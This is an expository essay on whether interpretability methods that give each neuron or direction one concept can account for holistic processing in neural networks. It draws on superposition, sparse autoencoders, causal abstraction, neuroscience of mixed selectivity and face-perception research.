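# Can unit-by-unit decomposition capture holistic representations in neural networks?

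## Units, directions and what counts as holistic

Unit-by-unit decomposition is a way of explaining a trained neural network by breaking it into small elements, either single neurons or fixed combinations of them, and giving each element its own concept, such as "dog snout" or "Arabic text". Much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms networks learn, uses this approach. Psychologists who study face recognition have argued that some perception does not work part by part, because the way people see a pair of eyes depends on the mouth below them. If networks process some inputs similarly, a list of elements with one concept each may miss something.

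In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sixteen square patches that show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Suppose a network had sixteen detectors, one per patch, and each responded equally strongly wherever its patch appeared in the picture. Because these responses wouldn't depend on how the patches were arranged, any later calculation that received only those sixteen numbers would give the same answer for the wolf and the elephant.

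The list could be repaired by tying every detector to a place. Sixteen patches and sixteen places make 256 detectors, such as "patch 7, top left", which together record the full arrangement. Adding up the right ones would tell these two pictures apart, but the same detectors would be useless for a second elephant made of different patches. Another option is to add an elephant detector to the list. The list would then contain the right answer, but it would not explain how sixteen patches in a certain order made that detector respond.

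### Layers, units and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit, which is either a single artificial neuron or, in a network that applies the same neuron all over an image, a channel. A layer of 512 units produces 512 activations per input, which together mark a point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

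A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the units in a layer, which gives one number per input. A single unit is the simplest case, with a weight of one on itself and zero on the others. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, usually by a unit or a direction.

Researchers often check whether a layer contains a feature by fitting a linear readout, also called a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) count a feature as recovered over a set of inputs if the readout is within a chosen error ε of the feature's true value on every input in the set.

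Garg and colleagues also separate the direction that a feature adds to the activations from the direction that reads it out. For example, in a layer of two units, the feature "cat" might add (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" might add (1, 1), so a text about a happy cat gives (2, 1). Subtracting unit two from unit one recovers the value of "cat" exactly, and unit two alone recovers the value of "happy" exactly; both values are 1. Someone who looked only at unit one would see it respond to both cats and happiness, and might conclude that the layer does not distinguish between the two.

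Many of the networks that researchers now study are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and images into small square patches. DINOv2-B/14, one of the vision transformers in the study by Doshi and colleagues, splits an image into 256 patches. Each token or patch has a position with its own list of activations, called the residual stream, which the transformer updates in stages. An attention step moves information between positions, with weights that depend on what the positions currently hold. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) step processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the residual stream. Vision transformers often have one extra position, the class token, which gathers information for the final label. In a standard vision transformer, patches can affect one another only through attention.

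The residual stream is one reason interpretability researchers moved from units to directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that individual coordinates have no special standing in some representations, including the residual stream. One can apply an invertible linear transformation to the coordinates and undo it in the weights that follow, and the network will behave identically with entirely different units. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single units but does not guarantee that they will.

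### Mixed units and superposition

Many units don't correspond to any single, simple feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a unit in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a unit in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

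A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were 80% sparse, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five in a pentagon.

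Sparsity matters because overlapping directions interfere. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When directions are only nearly perpendicular, each active feature leaks a little into the readouts of the others. If at most k features are active at once and each leaks no more than ε/k, the total error stays within ε. Garg and colleagues showed that on the order of k² log m units suffice to store m features with linear readouts when at most k are active, and that nearly that many are necessary. With nonlinear readouts, on the order of k log(m/k) units suffice. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the units that linear readouts require.

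However, a mixed unit does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off unit and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the unit fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit, even though the network has no superposition.

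Neither kind of mixing is holistic in itself. The Inception unit responds to a cat's face even when there is no car in the picture, and under superposition a layer's activations are the sum of what the active features contribute. By contrast, parts interact when one contributes more or less because another is present. The interaction is what remains of a response after subtracting the parts' separate contributions.

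### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is what mixes the units, the natural remedy is to look for the overlapping directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide auxiliary network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active dictionary directions. An atom is one of those dictionary directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. Let x be the activations of n units on one input. An encoder turns x into m numbers, where m is much larger than n:

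f = ReLU(Wx + b)

A decoder then rebuilds the activations:

x̂ = Df + c

Here W and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Column i of D is atom i, and fᵢ is the amount of that atom in the input. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum of the atom activations, weighted by λ, penalises using many atoms at once. The ReLU lets the encoder set an atom's activation to exactly zero when the evidence for that atom is weak, which filters out some of the interference that superposition causes.

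Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on a 512-unit MLP, using 8 billion samples of its activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. He and colleagues used a newer variant, the JumpReLU autoencoder. It sets an atom to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, and its loss penalises the number of active atoms instead of the sum of their activations. They trained it on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs of Qwen3 language models. For the smallest model, the dictionaries had roughly 16,000 or 65,000 atoms, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

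The loss does not depend on how the network computed x or on what later layers do with it. Bricken and colleagues treated this as an advantage, since it let them use the atoms' effects on the network's output as an independent check. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count it as a limitation because such dictionaries describe the activations that enter and leave a mechanism, and describing the mechanism itself takes further work.

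The autoencoder's loss does not determine the right level of description either. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a network that represents coloured shapes by combining three colours with three shapes. Six atoms would be enough to describe it, with two active for each object. An autoencoder with more atoms available could instead learn one for each of the nine combinations, so that each object would need only one active atom. In the limit, it could learn a separate atom for every data point. Finding a "red triangle" atom is therefore weak evidence that the network itself represents red triangles as wholes.

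### The linear representation hypothesis

Sparse autoencoders rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Elhage and colleagues split it into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe the activations in terms of features that make sense independently. Linearity means that each feature has a direction, so several active features produce the weighted sum of their directions. They add that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. A network can therefore process an input holistically and still represent the result linearly. In the wolf and elephant example, whether a picture shows an elephant may depend on the position of all sixteen patches, and "elephant" may still be a single direction in a late layer.

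Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Sharkey and colleagues support the weak form with evidence that linear probes succeed, that adding a direction to a network's activations can steer it, and that autoencoders find seemingly interpretable atoms. They also cite work showing that the strong form is false for some models, and report that other studies have refuted an early version that required every feature to be one-dimensional.

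A complete unit-by-unit explanation needs the strong form, in which all features are directions, because a list of directions would omit any other features. It also needs each direction to have a meaning of its own, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption. The two assumptions are independent. For example, a network might keep everything in directions but use some of them as a program uses a loop counter, whose value makes little sense to anyone who does not know the program. Some directions on the list would then match no concept. If both assumptions hold, a large enough list of directions would describe the whole computation.

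Holistic processing bears mainly on the second assumption. Elhage and colleagues define decomposability as requiring that a feature's meaning not depend on the values of other features. Smith doubts that this holds in general. In small language models, he found atoms that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical circuit, but the inputs that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. He thinks an atom's meaning is how the network uses it, which may not be the same everywhere.

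More modest projects need neither assumption. To show that a network represents a particular thing, a researcher needs to find only one good direction. Smith is criticizing a more ambitious plan to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe.

It is hard to say what would refute the strong form, because whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. A determined defender can therefore redescribe many apparent counterexamples to fit the hypothesis. Smith has since replied that a structure with a clear role in an algorithm still counts against the hypothesis if it fits the model of independent one-dimensional directions only after many ad hoc adjustments. That seems right, since the hypothesis is interesting only if "feature" has a fairly fixed meaning. In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that "is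 wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", and judged that the field had largely moved away from the strong view.

The wolf and the elephant have identical bags of patches, which illustrates a worry about treating representations as collections of separate features. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this picture a "bag of features" and observes that most computer programs use far more intricate data structures. It traces the concern back to work from 1961 and 1988.

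### Senses of "holistic" and "configural"

Psychologists have argued about wholes and parts for decades, mostly using faces as the example, and they do not agree on terminology. *Meanings, Mechanisms, and Measures of Holistic Processing* (Richler, Palmeri and Gauthier, 2012) found at least a dozen tasks that supposedly measure holistic face processing, and argued that the tasks measure several different things.

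In one sense, processing is holistic when people cannot ignore a part. Participants told to ignore the bottom halves of two faces are still influenced by them when judging whether the top halves match. Richler and colleagues call this a failure of selective attention. They prefer this sense of "holistic" to the others, partly because the failure predicts how well people recognise faces.

Other meanings concern arrangement. Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational”*, describe two kinds of relation between the parts of a face. First-order relations are the basic layout, with the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth. All faces share this layout, which helps people detect that something is a face. Second-order relations are the distances within the layout, such as the gap between the eyes, and they help people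 tell one face from another. Utz and Carbon (2026), in *Impaired configural processing for other-race faces revealed by the Thatcher illusion*, still make the same distinction. A network could be sensitive to the layout but not to the distances, so testing for one provides little evidence about the other.

The most demanding meaning of "holistic" is the template, a stored whole face that does not break down into parts or the relations between them. Piepers and Robbins consider it poorly supported. People would need many templates for every face they know to cover changes of viewpoint, expression and hairstyle, and there is evidence that they also process the parts of faces separately. Piepers and Robbins favour a model in which holistic and part-based processing run in parallel. Some researchers who accept that model confine the holistic component to the spacing of the parts, while others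 include the parts' shapes.

Evidence of one kind of holism is easy to mistake for evidence of another. Cheng and Little (2025), in *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, place accounts of face processing on a scale from weak to strong holism, following earlier work by Wenger and Townsend. At the weak end, a person examines the parts one at a time and stops as soon as one is enough for a decision. Further along, the person examines the parts simultaneously, and the parts may influence one another. At the strong end, the person pools information from all the parts. Using simple drawn faces, Cheng and Little obtained the composite effect, in which identical half-faces look different when joined to different other halves, and less so when the halves are misaligned. Yet the reaction times best fitted a mixture of one-at-a-time and simultaneous processing,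 without strong evidence of pooling. Richler and colleagues likewise note that some models that store whole-face templates predict the composite effect, as do some that store the parts on separate dimensions. So if a neural network shows the effect, that behaviour alone does not reveal the format of its representations.

From here on, "holistic processing" means that the response to a part depends on the other parts present. "Configural information" means information in the arrangement of parts, spatial or sequential, rather than in the parts themselves. Both Piepers and Robbins and Doshi and colleagues use these terms more broadly. Piepers and Robbins treat "holistic" and "configural" as equivalent when a person integrates all the spacing information in a face. Doshi and colleagues use "configural" for any computation in which the precise arrangement of parts affects the representation of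 an object. Psychologists usually call eyes and mouths "features", but here they are called parts because "feature" is used in its interpretability sense.

It is useful to distinguish configural information from holistic processing because a network can pass a test of arrangement without any interaction between parts. The 256 detectors tied to places carry configural information, but a network that only added up their outputs would involve no holistic processing, because each patch would contribute the same amount whatever surrounded it. Conversely, a unit that responded to eyes only when there was a mouth somewhere in the picture would be holistic but would ignore the arrangement.

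### Three questions about a whole-pattern computation

Suppose that a network does tell the wolf from the elephant. A linear readout that returns a high value for elephants and a low one for wolves, on new pictures as well as old ones, would show that the result can be read from one unit or direction. The earlier layers could still have done any amount of holistic processing, because the readout depends only on what the layer contains, not on how the network computed it.

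A list of units may not explain the computation that produced the result. Smith's example is a direction that responds to Arabic text. It might only detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar, and the label "Arabic" fits both cases. The elephant direction raises the same difficulty. If its response is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate contributions from the patches, then a list of place-specific units and their weights fully explains that step. If the patches interact, the explanation must also include which combinations matter and how.

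Current methods may miss a unit or direction that the network has, so a missing atom may be due to the dictionary rather than the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which the training data made the difference. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good atom for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-format text did.

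## Theory: when a whole can be written as a sum of its parts

Suppose a researcher cuts up photographs of two women, Anna and Beth, and makes four test faces by pairing either woman's eyes with either woman's mouth. A unit in a vision network gives one response to each face. If the eyes and the mouth contribute separately, the response follows the additive model:

r(a, b) = c + f(a) + g(b)

Here a stands for the eyes, b for the mouth, and c for the average response to all four faces. The eyes raise or lower the response by f(a), whatever the mouth, and the mouth raises or lowers it by g(b), whatever the eyes. Any remainder is the interaction:

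i(a, b) = r(a, b) − c − f(a) − g(b)

To find f for Anna's eyes, the researcher averages the responses to the two faces that contain them and subtracts c. The other contributions are calculated the same way. Two imaginary units show how different the results can be.

| Face | Additive unit | Matching unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's eyes, Anna's mouth | 6 | 1 |
| Anna's eyes, Beth's mouth | 4 | 0 |
| Beth's eyes, Anna's mouth | 3 | 0 |
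| Beth's eyes, Beth's mouth | 1 | 1 |

For the additive unit, c is 3.5. Anna's eyes add 1.5 and Beth's subtract 1.5, while Anna's mouth adds 1 and Beth's subtracts 1. Adding these values gives all four responses exactly, so the interaction is zero.

The matching unit responds when the eyes and the mouth come from the same woman. Its response averages 0.5 overall, for each pair of eyes, and for each mouth. The separate contributions are therefore zero, and the interaction is +0.5 for matching faces and −0.5 for mismatched ones. A researcher who varied the eyes and averaged over the mouths would conclude that the unit ignores eyes, and the same test on the mouths would suggest that it ignores mouths too.

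### Reading a match from one direction

Suppose the layer below has one unit for the eyes, x, which is +1 for Anna's and −1 for Beth's, and one for the mouth, y, coded the same way. Any weighted sum of the two has the form ux + vy + w. The matching faces score u + v + w and −u − v + w, and the mismatched faces score u − v + w and −u + v + w. Each pair adds up to 2w, so no choice of weights can put both matching faces above a cut-off and both mismatched faces below it.

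A hidden unit that computes the product xy solves the problem. The product is +1 for both matching faces and −1 for both mismatched ones, so the matching unit's response is (1 + xy)/2. The next layer can read the match from a single unit.

Ordinary networks don't usually have units that multiply, but two ReLU units can also detect whether the eyes and mouth match. ReLU(x − y) is 2 for Anna's eyes with Beth's mouth and 0 for the other three faces. ReLU(y − x) is 2 only for Beth's eyes with Anna's mouth. Their sum is 0 for a match and 2 for a mismatch. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the same method in a small network that compares inputs. They assign the variable "are these two equal?" to a pair of hidden units and count it as true when both units have the same activation.

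The match is thus a direction in the hidden layer, although it is not a direction in the layer below. Like the elephant detector, that direction shows the result but not how the network computes it. A list of the two hidden units, with their incoming and outgoing weights, would explain the computation completely, but the units would be labeled "Anna's eyes with Beth's mouth" and "Beth's eyes with Anna's mouth", which describe combinations of parts.

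The arrangement of parts can produce the same table. Suppose the eyes and the mouth can each appear on the left or right of a picture, and a unit should respond only when they are on the same side. Neither part's position affects the response on average, so no weighted sum of place-specific part detectors can produce it. A direction in a later layer can still represent the configural result "these parts are together, wherever they are".

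Some interactions are milder. If the four responses were 6, 4, 3 and 2, the additive model would fail, because switching from Anna's mouth to Beth's would lower the response by 2 with Anna's eyes but only by 1 with Beth's. On a logarithmic scale the model would fit perfectly, since each part multiplies the response by a fixed factor. No order-preserving change of scale can make the model fit the matching unit, because Beth's mouth lowers the response to Anna's eyes and raises the response to Beth's. A modest interaction, including the kind neuroscientists have measured in visual cortex, may reflect only a curved response scale.

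### The cost of listing combinations

With two women there are only four faces to keep track of. If a face has ten parts and each part comes in ten variants, a list of part detectors needs 100 entries. But there are 4,500 pairwise combinations (45 pairs of parts, with 100 combinations each) and ten billion whole faces.

The additive model for such a face has 91 free parameters, which are the constant and nine contributions for each part (the tenth is fixed because a part's contributions average to zero). Allowing every pairwise interaction adds 3,645 more. Describing a response that can differ arbitrarily from one whole face to the next takes ten billion.

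Storage limits alone don't rule out a detector for every whole. Only one whole face is present at a time, and when so few features are active, the bound from Garg and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Learning is a bigger obstacle. The network would have to be trained on all ten billion faces, or have a way to build detectors for faces that were not in its training data. The resulting list of detectors would also be too long for any researcher to read.

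However, these figures assume that the interactions follow no rule. The two ReLU units from the matching example still work for ten women, or for a thousand, if x and y give each woman a different number. The sum of the two units is then the distance between x and y, which is zero only when the numbers are equal. An explanation that listed a thousand matching pairs would be accurate, but it would not show that one comparison handles them all.

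### Nonlinear mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists draw the same distinction between additive and interacting responses. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to one variable, such as which object an animal has seen. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to several variables, and their effects add up. With nonlinear mixed selectivity, the variables interact, so the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the example of a "grandmother cell", which might respond to a blonde actress but not to blonde hair or to actresses in general.

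Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were remembering sequences of objects. Single neurons responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task in varied, seemingly disordered ways. Yet the researchers could decode every relevant aspect from the population, even after they had removed individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect. The matching example shows how this is possible, because a matching neuron has no average preference for either pair of eyes, but anyone who knows its response and the mouth can work out which eyes are present.

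Nonlinear mixing also makes a population more useful to a linear readout. On a graph with axes x and y, the four faces sit at the corners of a square, with the matching faces at opposite corners. A neuron that responds to a weighted sum of x and y adds a third axis, but the four points still lie in a plane. A neuron that responds to the product xy moves the matching corners to one side of that plane and the mismatched corners to the other. The points now form a tetrahedron, so a flat cut can separate any group of them from the rest. Of the 16 ways to sort four faces into two groups, including the two that put all four together, a linear readout can make 14 from the square and all 16 from the tetrahedron.

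The advantage grows with the size of the task. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, the number of classifications available to a linear readout rises exponentially with the dimensionality of the population's responses, and Rigotti and colleagues found that nonlinear mixing raises that dimensionality. Later areas can therefore read many whole-pattern results from a brain area with many nonlinearly mixing neurons, each as a direction in the population's activity.

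Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that coding combinations of features may also help the brain transmit information reliably through unreliable neurons. They report that sensory, decision-making and motor areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. The amount varies between areas. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, found more neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity in the prefrontal region than in the parietal region of macaques performing a working memory task.

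Mixed selectivity supports analysing directions more than it supports labelling neurons one by one. It also differs from superposition, where finding the overlapping directions would separate the mixed features. If the network has computed a real interaction between features, there may be no directions for single features that account for the unit's response. A sparse autoencoder might then return the combination as one atom.

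### Does complexity rule out explanation by parts?

Some critics think that interactions between components make unit-by-unit decomposition unworkable. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect more success from tracing every neuron. They add that networks often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which they take as evidence that how components are organised matters more than the components in isolation.

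Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out many unusual cases, which is where they expect safety problems to arise. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they suggest, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

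The compression argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever write a short, complete account of a large model, but it has little to do with whether the parts interact. An additive model with a trillion separate contributions would be far too long to read, yet each one could have a fixed meaning. The matching circuit takes only two lines to describe, even though its response comes entirely from interaction. A researcher may also want to explain just one behaviour, which needn't involve compressing the entire model.

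The evidence from removing layers is ambiguous too. A network may still function without a layer because other layers do similar work, so the removed layer could still have had a definite role. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which involves looking for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthening or suppressing them. When such a pattern is a fixed weighted combination of units, it is a direction. Their proposal is therefore compatible with much of what unit-by-unit decomposition assumes, although they reject building an explanation up from neurons and circuits.

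In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply that a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to start at the lowest level. Biologists explain ecosystems, organs and cells by their mechanisms, and each component may contain a further mechanism. No level is uniquely correct, so interpretability researchers can reject the charge of reductionism. This seems a fair defence of the field, but it gives less support to the search for a single definitive list of features, because Williams and colleagues also deny that a network has one true decomposition.

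In *Getting over Atomism*, a work in philosophy of biology, Burnston argues that critics of decomposition usually attack only one version of it, which he calls atomism. Atomism holds that a researcher should be able to specify what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and should then explain the system from those fixed functions. Burnston agrees that complexity refutes atomism, but he thinks decomposition survives in a weaker, "contextualist" form. This form requires only that researchers can specify what each part does within a given context, and that different parts change their functions across contexts in different ways.

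One of Burnston's examples is an experiment on the motor cortex by Canolty and colleagues. Monkeys either reached towards a target or moved a computer cursor through an electrode in the brain, and the same cells contributed to both tasks. Each cell's firing had a reliable relationship to a background electrical rhythm during reaching, and a different but equally reliable one during cursor control. He concludes that the cells had two functions, one for each task, and that researchers could study both. Another example is area MT of the visual cortex, where 94% of cells respond selectively to both motion and depth. Their role in representing depth stays the same whether or not the object is moving, so a cell can have several functions that do not interact.

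The matching unit fits this framework. Changing Beth's eyes to Anna's raises the response by 1 when the mouth is Anna's and lowers it by 1 when the mouth is Beth's, so the effect of the eyes is simple within each context. But if a face has ten parts with ten variants each, the other nine parts form the context for the eyes, and they can be combined in a billion ways. If the eyes had a different effect in each of these contexts, a contextualist explanation would be as long as a list of all the whole faces.

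Contextualism is therefore useful when a limited number of contexts matter, or when a rule groups them. Burnston similarly says that researchers must separate the changes of context that alter a part's function from those that don't. He admits that this may fail in some systems, because explaining a part might require explaining what set its context, and then what set that, until the mechanism includes the whole system. He regards this as an empirical worry to settle case by case.

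His argument shows that interaction between the parts does not by itself rule out an explanation by parts. But it does not defend a list that gives each unit one concept for all inputs, because such a list is close to what he calls atomism. Elhage and colleagues' notion of decomposability is vulnerable in the same way, because it requires that a feature's meaning not depend on the values of other features.

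### Holism about meaning

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, starts from a different kind of holism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Two models can give a word quite different coordinates but the same meaning if its nearest neighbours are the same in both.

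Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a rival picture. Perhaps "king" gets its meaning from features such as masculine, royal and leader, and its distance from "queen" merely follows from those features. One argument is that an autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations by adding atoms together, so the atoms must be the parts of what it rebuilds.

Grindrod answers with an analogy in which every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be identical, and one could rebuild the words by recombining them. But the strips would not be units of meaning, since they depend on the font and on where the sheets were cut. Similarly, an autoencoder can rebuild activations accurately from atoms that do not correspond to parts of any meaning.

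The atoms seem unlikely to be basic parts of meaning. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, which he chose because it activates few atoms and so favours the rival view. Four atoms contribute noticeably, but the strongest by far responds to forms of the word "grow", which leaves little for the others to add. Atoms sampled from a Google language model include references to roofs, air conditioning and video compression standards. Some dictionaries contain 34 million atoms, far more than there are words to explain. Training puts little pressure on an autoencoder with that many atoms to find a small set of building blocks.

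Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, rather than underneath it. This requires the features to be "countable". An autoencoder's features are directions in a continuous space, and between any two directions there is always another. If every direction were a meaningful feature, there would be infinitely many features, which would be hard to treat as nodes in a network. He replies that meaning seems to be discrete even though the space is continuous. Nobody expects a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", or between "Helen Keller" and "Jane Goodall". He allows exceptions, such as the shifting threshold for calling someone "tall", and claims only that the holistic picture remains possible as long as the space of meaningful features is at least partly discrete.

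Grindrod's network needs gaps between features, and countability does not guarantee them. The rational numbers are countable, yet there is always another one between any two. His evidence for the gaps is intuition about pairs of unrelated concepts. That intuition is much weaker for quantities such as size or time of day. Their intermediate values are meaningful, and researchers have found that models arrange some concepts of this kind along curves.

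Grindrod's holism is also largely compatible with the additive model. If each word's position were a sum of feature directions, the features would determine the distances between words, and every word would still have its place in a network of similarities. A model could therefore be holistic in his sense without any interaction between the parts of an input.

### What can replace the restriction to directions?

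Some of what a network represents may not be directions, and a more flexible readout could find it, but such a readout could also compute something the network has not. In the matching example, a linear readout cannot find the match in the layer that contains only x and y, which is the correct result because the network has not computed the match yet. A nonlinear readout can get the match from that same layer by multiplying x by y itself.

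Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm by intervening on its activations. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, takes the part of the activations thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables, and copies it from one run into the other. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, this is evidence that the network implements the algorithm. To find the relevant part, the researcher usually trains an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. Most studies restrict this map to linear functions.

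Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is almost uninformative. Under their assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some alignment map makes the two match perfectly. They assume that the inputs are countable, that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all of them, and that for each layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output. They also assume that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers and that the network solves the task. Roughly, an unrestricted map can compute from the activations what the algorithm would do, then supply activations that lead to the right output.

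Their experiments included a task much like the matching example. A small network received four inputs and had to output whether "the first two are equal" had the same truth value as "the last two are equal". With linear maps, the algorithm that separately computes the two comparisons fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse. With nonlinear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible maps produced the predicted output more than 80% of the time.

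The same thing happened with language models, where the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", with the answer "Juana". A flexible map perfectly matched untrained models of every size to an algorithm for this task. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted it nearly perfectly from the start. The fit of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively encouraging for linear representations, but said they could not justify the intuition formally.

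Geiger and colleagues connect this problem to older "triviality arguments", which convinced many philosophers that a mere mapping between a physical system's states and a program's states is too weak a test of whether the system runs the program. They also give an example in which what a circuit stores depends on the choice of variables. The circuit computes whether its first two inputs are equal and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without ever storing whether the last two are equal. A reversible change of variables turns it into a circuit that does store this. They argue that generalisation and prediction offer the most useful way to think about such cases.

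When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, it generalised poorly to sentences with different names. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the features of interest are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They do not offer a principled way to set that balance.

Linearity isn't sufficient either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. In one test, the researchers found a map that let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb, so that "the man" went with "is" and "the woman" with "are". English has no such rule, and the model did not itself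 use gender to choose verbs.

A more plausible target was the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Given 27 + 64, Llama 3.1 8B answers 91. If an intervention removed the carry, the answer should fall to 81, and Sutter and colleagues found a linear map that reliably produced such changes. They then deleted the two dimensions that the map used. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently did not need those two dimensions to add, although the researchers note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. It may still represent the carry elsewhere.

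Giving up the restriction to directions therefore requires another limit on what counts as a representation, set before the search begins. Testing on new combinations of parts is a reasonable start, because a readout that has memorised particular pairs should fail. Some real match signals pass this test. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports recordings from the primate prefrontal cortex during a number-comparison task. A readout trained on these recordings could tell whether two numbers were the same or different, even for pairs that were not used to train it.

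## Perception experiments with people

Psychologists cannot directly observe how a person represents a face, so they infer it from mistakes and response times. They change one part of a face, or the arrangement of all its parts, and measure how people's judgements change.

### Inversion and the Thatcher illusion

In 1969 Robert Yin tested how well people recognised pictures they had seen earlier, some upright and some upside down. The pictures showed faces and other things that people usually see one way up, such as houses and aeroplanes. Inversion hurt recognition of faces most. A common explanation is that people combine the parts of an upright face but have to work through an inverted one part by part. Piepers and Robbins treat the larger effect on faces as indirect evidence for this, because objects also become harder to recognise when inverted, and a larger drop need not mean a different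 kind of processing.

In a 1980 paper, Peter Thompson presented a photograph of Margaret Thatcher with only the eyes and mouth turned upside down. The altered face looks grotesque when upright, but almost normal when the whole picture is upside down. How the mouth looks therefore depends on the face around it.

Even so, adding two separate contributions and applying a cut-off could produce the illusion. Suppose a picture gets one point if the face is upright and another if the eyes and mouth are upside down from the viewer's position. The upright Thatcher picture scores two, a normal face scores one whichever way up it is, and the inverted Thatcher picture scores zero. A unit that responded only to scores above one would reproduce the illusion.

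### Parts alone and in whole faces

In Tanaka and Farah's part-whole experiment (1993), people learned a set of faces and then had to pick out a part they had seen, such as one person's nose. Sometimes they chose between two isolated noses, and sometimes between two whole faces identical except for the nose. They chose more accurately with whole faces. They also did better with normal faces than with faces whose parts were in the wrong places. Seeing a part within the whole made less difference for houses.

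This result is harder to explain by adding up the features. The eyes and mouth are the same in both faces, so they should add the same amount to each, and the choice should be no easier than with the noses alone. If a whole face helped only because it was a better reminder of what people studied, a whole house should help just as much.

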